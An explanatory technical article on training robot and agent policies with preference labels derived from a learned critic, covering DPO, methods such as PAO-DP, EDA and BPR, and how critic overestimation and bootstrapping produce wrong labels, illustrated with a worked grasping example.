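# Preference optimization with labels from a learned critic: how the labels are made, how they go wrong and how they are kept reliable

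## Critics, preference pairs and preference optimization

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of options. A label marks the better option in each pair, and training shifts the model towards it. The approach is best known from language models, where people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Robots and other control systems can learn the same way from pairs of movements, but some researchers have replaced the human judge with a critic, a second learned model that estimates how much future reward each movement will bring. The movement with the higher estimate gets the label "preferred".

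Errors in the critic's estimate carry over to the labels made from it. Explaining how requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state s (for a robot arm, roughly what its cameras and joint sensors register), a policy π chooses an action a, and a reward r follows, which is just a number. The return is the sum of rewards from that step on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions of two expected returns. The state value V(s) is the return to expect from s if the policy makes every choice. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to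 expect if the system takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) is the gap between them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a robot gripper hovers over a mug and has four possible grasps. The reward is 1 if the mug comes up and 0 if it does not, so the Q-value of a grasp is simply its success rate. The robot's starting policy imitates recorded data in which A, B and C occur equally often and D never occurs. A neural network seldom gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so D keeps 1%. (The numbers are invented.)

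| Grasp | True success rate | Critic's estimate | Chance under the starting policy | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.33 | +0.14 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.33 | +0.04 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.56 |

The state value under this policy is 0.66. The critic's estimates for the three grasps in the data are each off by a few points, but it still ranks them correctly. Its estimate for D is far off, and nothing in the data reveals the error.

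### How a critic learns

One way to train a critic is to wait for the end of each attempt and fit the estimate to the return that actually came. The common alternative is bootstrapping, where the training target contains the critic's own estimate for a later state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, write the simplest such update as

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γ V(s′) − V(s)),

where s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. Their chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates it with a drive home, in which the "reward" is minutes spent and there is no discount. A driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The new target for "leaving the highway" is therefore 10 + 10 = 20, which is 5 more than the old estimate, and with α = 1/2 the estimate rises from 15 to 17.5.

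The driver actually needed 13 minutes from the truck, so the whole stretch took 23. A learner who had waited until the front door would have corrected the estimate to 19. The bootstrapped update came sooner, but it copied the three-minute error in the later estimate. A critic for Q-values works the same way. Its target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is an action the policy would take next. If Q is wrong for that action, the update carries the error back to the value of the earlier action.

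Some critics avoid this. The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a value function to help train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a large model that takes in images and instructions. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) fitted that value function to observed returns. They concede that a Q-function trained on data from other policies would in principle be a better estimator, but they chose theirs because it was simple and "highly reliable".

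How long a critic's error lasts depends on whether the system can still act. In online learning, the robot keeps trying actions, so it eventually attempts grasp D and drops the mug, and the failure is used to correct the critic. Offline learning uses a fixed set of recorded experience from some behavior policy (people, scripts, earlier robots) and allows no new trials. Levine and colleagues describe the offline problem as answering "what if" questions, because a policy has to act differently from the recorded behavior to outperform it, and the data include the fewest examples of those different actions.

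### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two options and the name of the winner. For a robot the options may be two actions in the same state or two segments, meaning short stretches of recorded movement. To train on such pairs one needs a rule connecting scores with wins, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It makes the probability that x beats y a logistic function, written σ, of the difference between their scores:

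P(x beats y) = σ(score(x) − score(y)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score(x) − score(y))))

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scores to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings likewise gives the probability that one player beats the other.

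A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. Q-values and advantages in the same state differ by the constant V(s), so they yield identical comparisons. This no longer holds for segments that pass through different states, so the choice of score matters there. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task with reward only at the goal. Two segments both fall short of the goal, one heading towards it and the other away. Both have a summed reward of zero, but the segment heading towards the goal has the higher summed advantage, and most people would prefer it.

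### Direct preference optimization

The older recipe for using preferences had two stages: fit a reward model to the comparisons, then run reinforcement learning against that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the second stage. The method, DPO for short, starts from a policy that should score highly without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training. Formally the policy maximizes its expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π_ref, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. This problem has an exact solution:

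π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(score(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Each action keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(s) rescales everything to sum to one. The temperature β sets how strongly scores count. Solving for the score gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the state. In a comparison between two actions in that state the extra term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry probability can be written with policy probabilities alone. DPO's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, with a⁺ for the preferred action and a⁻ for the rejected one:

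loss = −log σ( β log(π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)) − β log(π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)) )

When training begins, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability that a⁺ wins is 0.5. If the policy then doubles the probability of a⁺ and halves that of a⁻, the implied probability rises to 0.80 with β = 1 but only to 0.53 with β = 0.1. With the smaller β, the policy therefore has to move much further from the reference to fit the same label.

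The DPO loss uses the preference label but no score or reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO also does not depend on how the samples were generated, so it is convenient for old data, but that a falling loss does not guarantee a rising expected reward.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss for segments, with the log-ratios summed over the steps. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) works with single actions and uses a critic's Q-value as the score. This leaves the mathematics unchanged, but *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) points out that the closed form assumes the true Q-function. The table shows how much this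 assumption matters for the four grasps by applying the closed form to the starting policy twice, first with the true success rates as scores and then with the critic's estimates.

| Scores used | A | B | C | D | True success rate of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| True values, β = 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| True values, β = 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
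| Critic, β = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Critic, β = 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Weighting the scores more heavily (a lower β) helps when they are the true values. When they are the critic's values, a light weight helps because A and B become more likely and C less likely, but a heavier weight makes the robot worse than it was before training. DPO would reach the same policies if its labels covered all pairs of grasps and followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities for these scores.

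Many current robot policies are diffusion or flow policies. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action by removing the noise over many small steps, while a flow policy learns a velocity field that carries noise to an action along a deterministic path. Both can represent several distinct good grasps at once, but the probability π(a|s) required by the DPO loss is hard to compute for either, so practical methods approximate it.

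### Where the comparison comes from

The DPO loss has the same form regardless of who or what produced the label, but the causes of labeling errors depend heavily on the source.

When a person compares two options, their judgement is the ground truth, or as close to it as possible. The errors are slips and inconsistencies, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when one option is clearly better.

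A reward model learns to predict such choices, so its ground truth is what people would choose on pairs they have not yet seen. Christiano and colleagues trained one on contractors' comparisons of clips one to two seconds long and used it to supply the reward for all remaining experience. This is usually enough for language models because, as Hejna and colleagues observe, developers treat the conversation as a one-step problem with one prompt, one answer and one reward. But the value of a grasp depends mostly on what happens next, which a score for the present moment doesn't capture.

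A critic fills this gap because it estimates the whole return to come. One can measure the true return by executing grasp A a hundred times and counting the mugs lifted, so critic-made labels are unusually easy to check in principle. But "correct" now means only that the preferred action earns more of a reward somebody chose, given the policy that takes over afterwards. At Physical Intelligence, each attempt gets an outcome label, and those labels determine the reward. If the reward counts lifted mugs whether or not they crack, a perfect critic will favor a crushing grip, and its labels will be correct by that standard. A better reward is also hard to write down. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls reward engineering from camera images "notoriously hard" and goes back to asking people for their preferences.

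### Why use a critic at all

The usual reason for using a critic instead of human labelers is cost. Zhang and colleagues adopted a critic because preference data take "a lot of manpower and material resources", and Luu and colleagues, who derive labels from a progress measure, call manual annotation expensive and hard to scale. Human labels are not obviously expensive on a small scale, however. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments answered each query in three to five seconds, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

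The first problem with human labelling is the amount of video. In *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 12 annotators labelled 100 robot recordings. Giving numerical progress scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the results without revision. Marking where subtasks end and where the execution is poor took 1.5 minutes, and reviewers accepted 90%. Neither task is a preference comparison, but the figures suggest how long it takes to judge robot video closely. Physical Intelligence's pre-training data run to tens of thousands of hours, and even at the faster rate, 10,000 hours of video would need 15,000 hours of labelling. With a critic, people can mark each attempt once, as a success or a failure, and the critic turns that mark into a label for every action in the attempt.

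People are poor judges of single robot actions. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that when a robot's body is unlike ours, it is hard to tell whether a particular action in a particular state is any good. Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons than clips for the same result. A critic can score single actions, and there is some evidence that its scores are informative. In *AWLS* (2026), a critic trained without labels showing which demonstrated actions had added noise still gave the clean ones higher advantages. A randomly chosen clean action outranked a randomly chosen noisy one 85 to 92% of the time, depending on the task. *AWLS* uses advantages as weights, but this statistic compares pairs of actions, so it is fairly direct evidence about preference labels. It probably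 overstates their reliability, though, since spotting added noise should be easier than choosing between two sensible grasps.

A critic can also compare actions that a robot could not both try from the same state. A robot that has knocked over a mug cannot go back to the same instant and test a different grasp, so recordings rarely contain two actions from one state. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) uses good-or-bad labels on actions instead of preference pairs. With a critic, one can score both the recorded action and an alternative sampled from the policy.

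That convenience also carries risks, all of which appear in the four grasps. Critics tend to overestimate. Here the critic rates B 0.05 too high, which halves A's true lead of 0.10, and it rates A 0.02 too low, which leaves a lead of only 0.03. Critics can also give almost any value to unseen actions such as D, and all three pairs that include D get the wrong label. A policy trained on those labels exploits the critic's error when it moves towards D, which the critic overrates. Averaging over the starting policy's own choices does not reveal these errors, because the critic's average estimate and the true success rate are both 0.66.

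## How a critic's scores become preference labels

To turn a critic's estimates into preference labels, one first trains the critic on recorded data. Then, for each state, one proposes candidate actions, scores them, picks a winner and updates the policy on the resulting pair. Every step involves a design choice, so two systems with the same critic can produce quite different labels.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published an early version of the whole procedure, called PAO-DP. They described it as the first attempt to combine preference optimization with diffusion policies in offline reinforcement learning.

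### PAO-DP step by step

PAO-DP trains its critic with implicit Q-learning, whose training targets use only recorded actions. It also trains a diffusion model to imitate those actions. This behavior model supplies the candidate actions and serves as the reference policy.

For each recorded state, PAO-DP samples ten actions from the behavior model and keeps the one with the highest Q-value. (The derivation calls for a random draw that favors high Q-values, but always taking the top action worked very well in most tasks.) PAO-DP then compares this action with the recorded one and labels whichever has the higher Q-value as preferred. This is a hard label because it ignores the size of the difference.

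The policy trains on the pair with a DPO loss modified to allow for some wrong labels, plus an ordinary imitation loss that keeps it close to the data. The critic, the behavior model and the policy all train at the same time, so the label for a given pair can change during training.

In the example of the four grasps, suppose the recording shows grasp B. Ten samples from the starting policy include at least one A about 98% of the time. If they include no D, A nearly always scores highest and is correctly preferred to B, by 0.78 to 0.75. But each sample has a 1% chance of being D, so about 10% of the sets contain at least one. In those sets D scores highest, with its false score of 0.95, and is preferred to the recorded grasp. D is therefore the preferred action in about 10% of the pairs, ten times its share of the samples.

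### The comparison with weighted regression

When PAO-DP appeared, a common way to improve a diffusion policy with a critic was weighted regression. This keeps the imitation loss but counts some recorded actions more than others:

loss = −exp(Q(s, a) / β) × log π(a|s), for each recorded action a

The exponential comes from the same closed form that DPO starts from. With β = 0.1 and the critic's estimates, a recorded A has 1.35 times the weight of a recorded B and 27 times the weight of a recorded C. D has no weight because it appears in no recording.

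Zhang and colleagues object that weighted regression learns only from recorded actions, so the data limit how good the policy can become, and that it is too sensitive to errors in Q. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in one Q-value changes that action's weight by a factor of 2.7, whereas a hard label changes only if the error reverses the order of the two actions. Both points are fair, but learning only from recorded actions also keeps D out of training.

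The tests of PAO-DP used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets for simulated tasks. D4RL scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert, and a policy can exceed 100. In the Kitchen tasks a robot arm completes several chores in sequence, in AntMaze a four-legged robot navigates a maze, and in Adroit a robotic hand handles a pen. The closest rival, IQL+EDP, also combines a diffusion policy with implicit Q-learning but updates the policy by weighted regression.

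| Task group | PAO-DP, late average | Weighted regression, late average | PAO-DP, best checkpoint | Weighted regression, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 67.5 | 59.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |
| AntMaze | 79.7 | 73.4 | 96.7 | 89.2 |
| Adroit | 80.6 | 71.3 | 121.6 | 134.3 |

The late average covers ten consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) and is more realistic than the best-checkpoint score, since nobody can pick the best checkpoint without testing them all. PAO-DP's lead in Kitchen is 8.1 points on the late average but only 1.4 on the best checkpoint, so most of the advantage there seems to come from steadier training. On the best checkpoint, PAO-DP keeps its lead in AntMaze but falls clearly behind in Adroit.

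PAO-DP was not the best method on the locomotion tasks, in which simulated legged robots learn to run. It averaged 78.5, and IQL+EDP scored higher on five of the nine datasets and tied on a sixth. On one dataset for a hopping robot, PAO-DP scored 57.4, while another form of weighted regression scored 78.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is due to the kind of reward. Kitchen and AntMaze have sparse rewards, which tend to produce pairs with a large difference in quality. Locomotion rewards are smoother, so the two actions in a pair may be almost equally good, and the policy then learns little from the label.

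Each score is an average over only three random seeds, which is enough to take a 16-point lead on one of the large mazes seriously, but not a 0.7-point lead (83.0 against 82.3) on one of the medium ones. The published settings for that medium maze dataset set the assumed share of wrong labels to 0.5, which makes the loss weight each label and its opposite equally. If the published setting is correct, the critic's labels contributed nothing to the score.

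### Which candidates to compare

Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the middle or the lowest-scoring of the ten candidates into the pair. On the Kitchen dataset with complete demonstrations, the highest-scoring candidate gave the best policy. But on a large maze, without the allowance for wrong labels, it gave a worse policy than either of the others. With a large allowance, the three choices gave similar results.

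The lowest-scoring candidate is the better choice for the pair because the recorded action usually wins against it, so training mostly reinforces what is in the data. The highest-scoring candidate usually beats the recorded action, but it may score highest only because the critic overrates it. Such overrating is probably less common with the Kitchen data, which are cleaner.

One can also avoid always pairing the highest-ranked candidate with the lowest. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works with language agents, sampling 16 candidate actions per turn and ranking them with a learned critic. It then takes a random action from the top half as preferred and a random one from the bottom half as rejected. Applied to the grasps, this would make D the preferred action in about 2% of the pairs, compared with 15% if the top-ranked action were always preferred. However, the average gap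 in quality between the two actions is smaller.

*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) draws both actions from the current policy rather than from the recording. The comparisons are then between actions the policy might take at that stage of training. But as the policy moves away from the recorded data, so do the actions the critic has to score.

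### Hard and soft labels

A soft label expresses the size of the critic's preference, which a hard label discards, as a probability. This probability usually comes from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the difference between the Q-values. The table gives these probabilities for grasps A, B and C, with the differences first divided by 0.1.

| Pair | Critic's lead | Hard label | Soft label from the critic | Soft label from the true success rates |
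|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.03 | A wins | 57% | 73% |
| A over C | 0.33 | A wins | 96% | 95% |
| B over C | 0.30 | B wins | 95% | 88% |

The hard labels are all correct, but they don't distinguish A's narrow lead over B from its large lead over C. A small change in the critic's scores can also flip the hard label for a close pair. If the critic rated B at 0.79 instead of 0.75, the hard label for A and B would flip, while the soft label would move only from 57% to 48%.

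Hard labels lose less information about the gap between two responses when many people provide them. Even if most people prefer A to B, some will choose B, and the share of votes shows how close the two are. The Bradley-Terry model relies on this variation. A fixed critic gives the same answer every time, so a thousand hard labels for A and B contain no more information than one.

One weakness of soft labels is that they depend on the scale of the Q-values. If a critic doubled all its estimates, the hard labels would stay the same, but the soft label for A over C would rise from 96% to 99.9%. Soft labels also offer little protection when the critic is badly wrong about an unseen action. The soft label for D over A is 85%, and for D over C it is 99%. They help much more when the critic is slightly wrong about similar actions.

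Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control*, extend soft labels to more than two actions. Their method, Efficient Diffusion Alignment (EDA), samples 16 candidates from a behavior model, scores them with an implicit Q-learning critic and turns the scores into target probabilities:

target for action k = exp(Q(s, a_k)) / (sum of exp(Q(s, a_i)) over all candidates)

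With scores again divided by 0.1, the targets for one each of A, B and C are 56%, 42% and 2%. As in DPO, the policy's log-ratios to the behavior model determine its probabilities for the same candidates, and training moves these probabilities toward the targets.

To compare hard and soft labels, Chen and colleagues also trained a version whose labels record only which candidate came top. With two candidates, this is exactly DPO. Across nine locomotion datasets, the soft version generally did better, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. They explain that with more candidates, the top one is more likely to be an action unlike those in the data. The same effect appears with the grasps, where D has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and about a 40% chance among 50. A hard label gives D the whole win whenever D appears, whereas the soft target for a typical set of 16 that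 includes D gives it about 38%.

This is the most direct evidence that soft labels from a critic work better than hard ones, but it comes only from locomotion tasks. Hard labels discard the most information when the actions being compared are similar, which is probably common in locomotion. The comparison doesn't show how large the difference would be in tasks like Kitchen and AntMaze, where PAO-DP did well with hard labels.

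Srinivasan and Knottenbelt make the same complaint about DPO, that it ignores "how much more" one action is preferred. Their solution, Behavior Preference Regression (BPR), drops the label altogether and fits the policy to a numerical difference. The general form, which they take from earlier work on language models, is a squared error:

loss = [ (f(a₁) − f(a₂)) − λ × (log(π(a₁)/π_ref(a₁)) − log(π(a₂)/π_ref(a₂))) ]²

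BPR uses the log-probability of an action under the behavior model as f, and makes the reference policy π_ref proportional to exp(Q). This reverses the obvious choice, which would be to use the Q-value for f and the behavior model for π_ref. With λ = 1, the value the paper uses throughout, the solution is the familiar policy proportional to the behavior model's probability times exp(Q).

In the grasp example, the behavior model keeps A ahead of D even though the critic scores D higher. The critic's lead for D, divided by 0.1, is 1.7, but A is 33 times as likely as D under the starting policy, which adds ln 33 ≈ 3.5 in A's favor. This fails if the critic's error is too large for the behavior model to outweigh.

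BPR averaged about 83 on AntMaze, compared with 80 for PAO-DP, and about 91 on locomotion, compared with 79. These scores are only roughly comparable because BPR uses a different type of critic and its scores come from the final checkpoint over five seeds. On datasets with camera images, BPR did well for simpler bodies, but plain imitation scored higher on all three humanoid datasets.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt also show that results can depend heavily on which policy's returns the critic estimates. Their standard critic estimates returns under the policy in training, while a more stable alternative uses the behavior policy that produced the data. Switching to the alternative lowered scores only slightly on locomotion (from 101 to 96 on one hopper dataset), but on one of the large mazes the score fell from 70 to 10. To solve such a maze, a policy has to combine parts of different recorded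 attempts, and a critic that estimates returns under the old behavior undervalues the first step of a new combination. BPR forms no labels, but labels from such a critic would presumably have the same problem.

### Getting the preference into the policy

Chen and colleagues get the action probabilities for the DPO loss from a diffusion policy by building the policy from a network that outputs a single number for each noisy action. The sampler uses the slope of that number to remove noise, and the number itself equals the action's log-probability up to a constant that cancels when two actions are compared. The choice of policy mattered, since simple Gaussian policies trained with the same loss did worse than plain imitation.

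*NORA-1.5* (2025), a vision-language-action model trained on automatically generated preferences, replaces the log-probability with an approximation based on the flow model's prediction error. The loss falls when the policy's error on the preferred action sequence shrinks relative to its error on the rejected one, with both errors measured against the reference model's. Its preferences come from a world model and from comparisons between actions, so its success does not show that a critic's labels would work as well.

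Once a critic exists, the policy may need few labels. EDA kept about 95% of its locomotion performance when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1% of the Q-labelled data. Fine-tuning converged in about 20,000 steps, whereas pretraining usually takes a million. Using fewer labels doesn't reduce the experience needed to train the critic, and a finished critic can produce more labels with very little compute. The result would be more useful to someone who wanted to check each label by hand or by experiment, because a small set might be enough.

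### Language agents

An agent built on a language model may need a dozen steps to complete a task, and whether it succeeded may be clear only at the end. A preference between two whole attempts does not show which step made the difference. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) therefore ranks individual steps for a web agent. At each page, the language model proposes several actions. A tree search tries them and records how often each leads to success, while a frozen copy of the model ranks them by how useful they appear. Each action's Q-value is a weighted average of its success rate and a score from this ranking.

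Agent Q forms a pair only if the two Q-values differ by more than a threshold. This is a compromise between hard and soft labels, because it leaves out close pairs but still records only the winner of each remaining pair. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude the pair A and B but keep A and C, as well as every pair with D.

On OpenTable, a restaurant booking site, DPO on whole attempts reached a success rate of 71.8%. Step-level pairs from the search results alone raised it to 75.2%, and adding the model's rankings raised it to 81.7%. On a simulated shop where tasks take about half as many steps, the full method gained only 0.9 percentage points over DPO on whole attempts. These results are weak evidence about labels from a learned critic. Part of each estimate is a measured success rate, because Agent Q's search can go back to a page and try a different action. The other part comes from a model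 that Putta and colleagues did not train for the purpose. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes similar methods for mathematical reasoning that turn high- and low-value steps from a search tree into DPO pairs.

Zhou and colleagues' method is closer to the robot case because it uses a learned critic and a fixed set of past conversations. The agent writes code with a simulated human partner in up to ten rounds, and a solution succeeds if it passes ten hidden tests. The critic estimates the advantage of each turn. Its training uses pairs of whole conversations and raises the summed advantages of the more successful one in each pair. The critic then ranks new candidate turns, and the agent trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

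| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| DPO on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| DPO on single turns, learned critic | 40.4% |
| Same, but the critic outputs a score from an added layer | 36.2% |
| Same, but the critic does not see the reference solution | 31.2% |

The last row matters most. During training, the critic has access to the correct solution, which the agent never sees. Without that access, the critic's labels led to a worse agent than using no critic. The critic also needed enough data, and with 3,000 training examples the method still trailed DPO on whole conversations. In robotics, a counterpart to the correct solution is the exact state of the scene, which a critic can receive in simulation while the policy receives only camera images. Recordings of real robots often lack this information.

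### Critics without preference pairs

Since 2024, much of the work on diffusion and flow policies has used critics without forming preference pairs. *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) groups existing offline methods by whether they select among sampled actions, reweight the imitation loss, add the Q-value to the training objective or use it to guide denoising.

Selecting actions by their critic scores is the closest to making labels. In one variant of *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an imitation policy proposes several actions and the robot executes the one with the highest score, with no further policy training. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) selects an action the same way and then refines it. Such methods can compete with preference training. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier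 selection method averaged 85.9 on four AntMaze datasets, slightly ahead of EDA's 84.3, but scored 82.1 on locomotion, behind EDA's 87.3.

Other methods use the critic's gradient to change the action in the direction that raises its Q-value. If the policy generates each action over many steps, the gradient usually has to pass back through all of them, which makes training noisy and unstable according to *Q-Flow* (2026). *QF3* (2026) avoids this with a one-step prediction and limits each correction so that the critic scores only actions close to past experience. *RL Token* (2026) trains a small policy to maximize the critic's value while staying near the short action sequence (action chunk) that a vision-language-action model proposes. Both methods learn online, so new attempts can correct the critic.

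| Use of the critic | What the policy learns from | Actions the critic scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression | The size of each Q-value | Recorded actions |
| Hard labels | The order of two Q-values | Sampled actions, sometimes also recorded ones |
| Soft labels | The differences between Q-values | Sampled actions |
| Selection when acting | Nothing, since the critic only picks the action | Sampled actions |
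| Following the slope | The direction in which Q rises | The policy's own actions or ones near them |

Findings about using a critic to select among samples apply well to preference labels, because PAO-DP also begins by picking the highest-scoring of several samples. Findings about the slope of the critic's score apply less directly, because a critic can rank two grasps correctly even if its slope is misleading at both, or rank them in the wrong order even if its slope is good near each.

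## How value errors turn into wrong labels

Critics tend to rate actions too highly, and much of the research on critic errors has tried to reduce that bias. But a preference label depends only on the difference between two scores, so overestimation can make the label wrong only when it is larger for one action than for the other.

### Why critics overestimate

In Q-learning, a standard way to train a critic, the target for an action contains the value of the best action in the next state:

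target = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Suppose five actions in the next state are each worth 0.5, and the critic's estimate of each is off by a random amount between −0.1 and +0.1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the five estimates is above 0.5 in 31 cases out of 32.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of this bias. They assumed n equally good actions with independent errors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε. The highest of n such errors lies, on average, a fraction n/(n+1) of the way from −ε to +ε. The target is therefore too high by

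γ × (2ε × n/(n+1) − ε) = γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

For the five actions this comes to 0.067 before discounting, and it approaches 0.1 with more actions. The bias disappears if the best action's lead is too large for the errors to change which action scores highest. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and small in games, where few moves are. Robot grasping is probably more like navigation. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) relates the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

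The errors don't have to be independent, or even random, for the highest estimate to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but not all correct, the highest is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. The paper also compares the estimates of DQN, a Q-learning system that learns Atari games from screen images, with the returns it went on to earn. The estimates ended up consistently too high. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores dropped when the overestimation began.

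A critic can avoid the maximum by averaging over the actions its policy would choose. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested both rules by adding zero-mean noise to the Q-values. With the maximum, the critic learned faster but its values settled above the true optimum, while with the average the noise had little effect. The implicit Q-learning critics used in PAO-DP and EDA fall between the two because they fit an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at extreme settings the expectile approaches an upper envelope of the Q-values, so these critics presumably still overestimate somewhat.

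### How bootstrapping spreads the bias

Bootstrapping passes the overestimate back to earlier actions. If c is the overestimate before discounting and every update adds it again, the excess k steps before the goal is

γc + γ²c + … + γᵏc

With γ = 0.95, this sum approaches 19c on long paths.

Van Hasselt demonstrated the build-up with simulated roulette. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an average loss of about 5 cents, or stop playing for a reward of $0. Each bet led back to the same table, so overestimating one bet raised the estimates of the others. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Thrun and Schwartz found similar overestimates in a simulated navigation task where the largest possible reward was 1. One of their critics often overestimated values by 10 or more.

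### Double Q-learning and the lower of two critics

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, trains two critics on separate experience. One critic picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. If the first critic picks an action only because it overestimates that action's value, the second is not especially likely to overestimate it too. The method can instead underestimate the true maximum, because the chosen action is not always the best one.

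Robot policies choose from a continuous range of actions, so there is no list of actions to take a maximum over. Actor-critic methods instead adjust the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly, and then use the policy's actions in the critic's targets. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this also causes overestimation under some basic assumptions. They measured it in DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method, on two simulated legged robots. Over a million training steps, the critic's average estimate for 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy.

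Double Q-learning reduced the bias in this setting but did not remove it. The two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors were not independent. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore put the lower of the two estimates into every target:

target = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

They called the full method TD3. Removing the minimum and leaving everything else in place had very different effects on the four robots they tested:

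| Simulated robot | Average return, TD3 | Average return without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the minimum can also overcorrect. If two critics have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56s on average. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several experiments that found such underestimation. In *Diffusion Actor-Critic*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024) considered the minimum over an ensemble too pessimistic and replaced it with a lower confidence bound, which subtracts less for uncertainty.

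Fujimoto and colleagues accepted some underestimation of action values because a policy avoids underrated actions, which tends to keep those errors from spreading. This reasoning is weaker for preference labels. If the critic underrates a good action enough to rank it below a worse one, the label is wrong and the policy learns to avoid the good action.

### When an error flips a label

Suppose the better of two actions has a true lead of d. The critic names the wrong winner only if it overrates the worse action by more than d relative to the better one. If both errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2, and

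flip probability = Φ(−d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to the grasps that appear in the data.

| Pair | True lead | Flips, s = 0.05 | Flips, s = 0.1 | Flips, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| A over C | 0.30 | 0.001% | 2% | 14% |

For A over D, the formula with s = 0.1 gives a flip probability of less than one in a million, yet the critic in the example gets this pair wrong. Its error of 0.85 on D comes from a lack of data, and a normal distribution fitted to errors on familiar grasps doesn't account for this kind of error.

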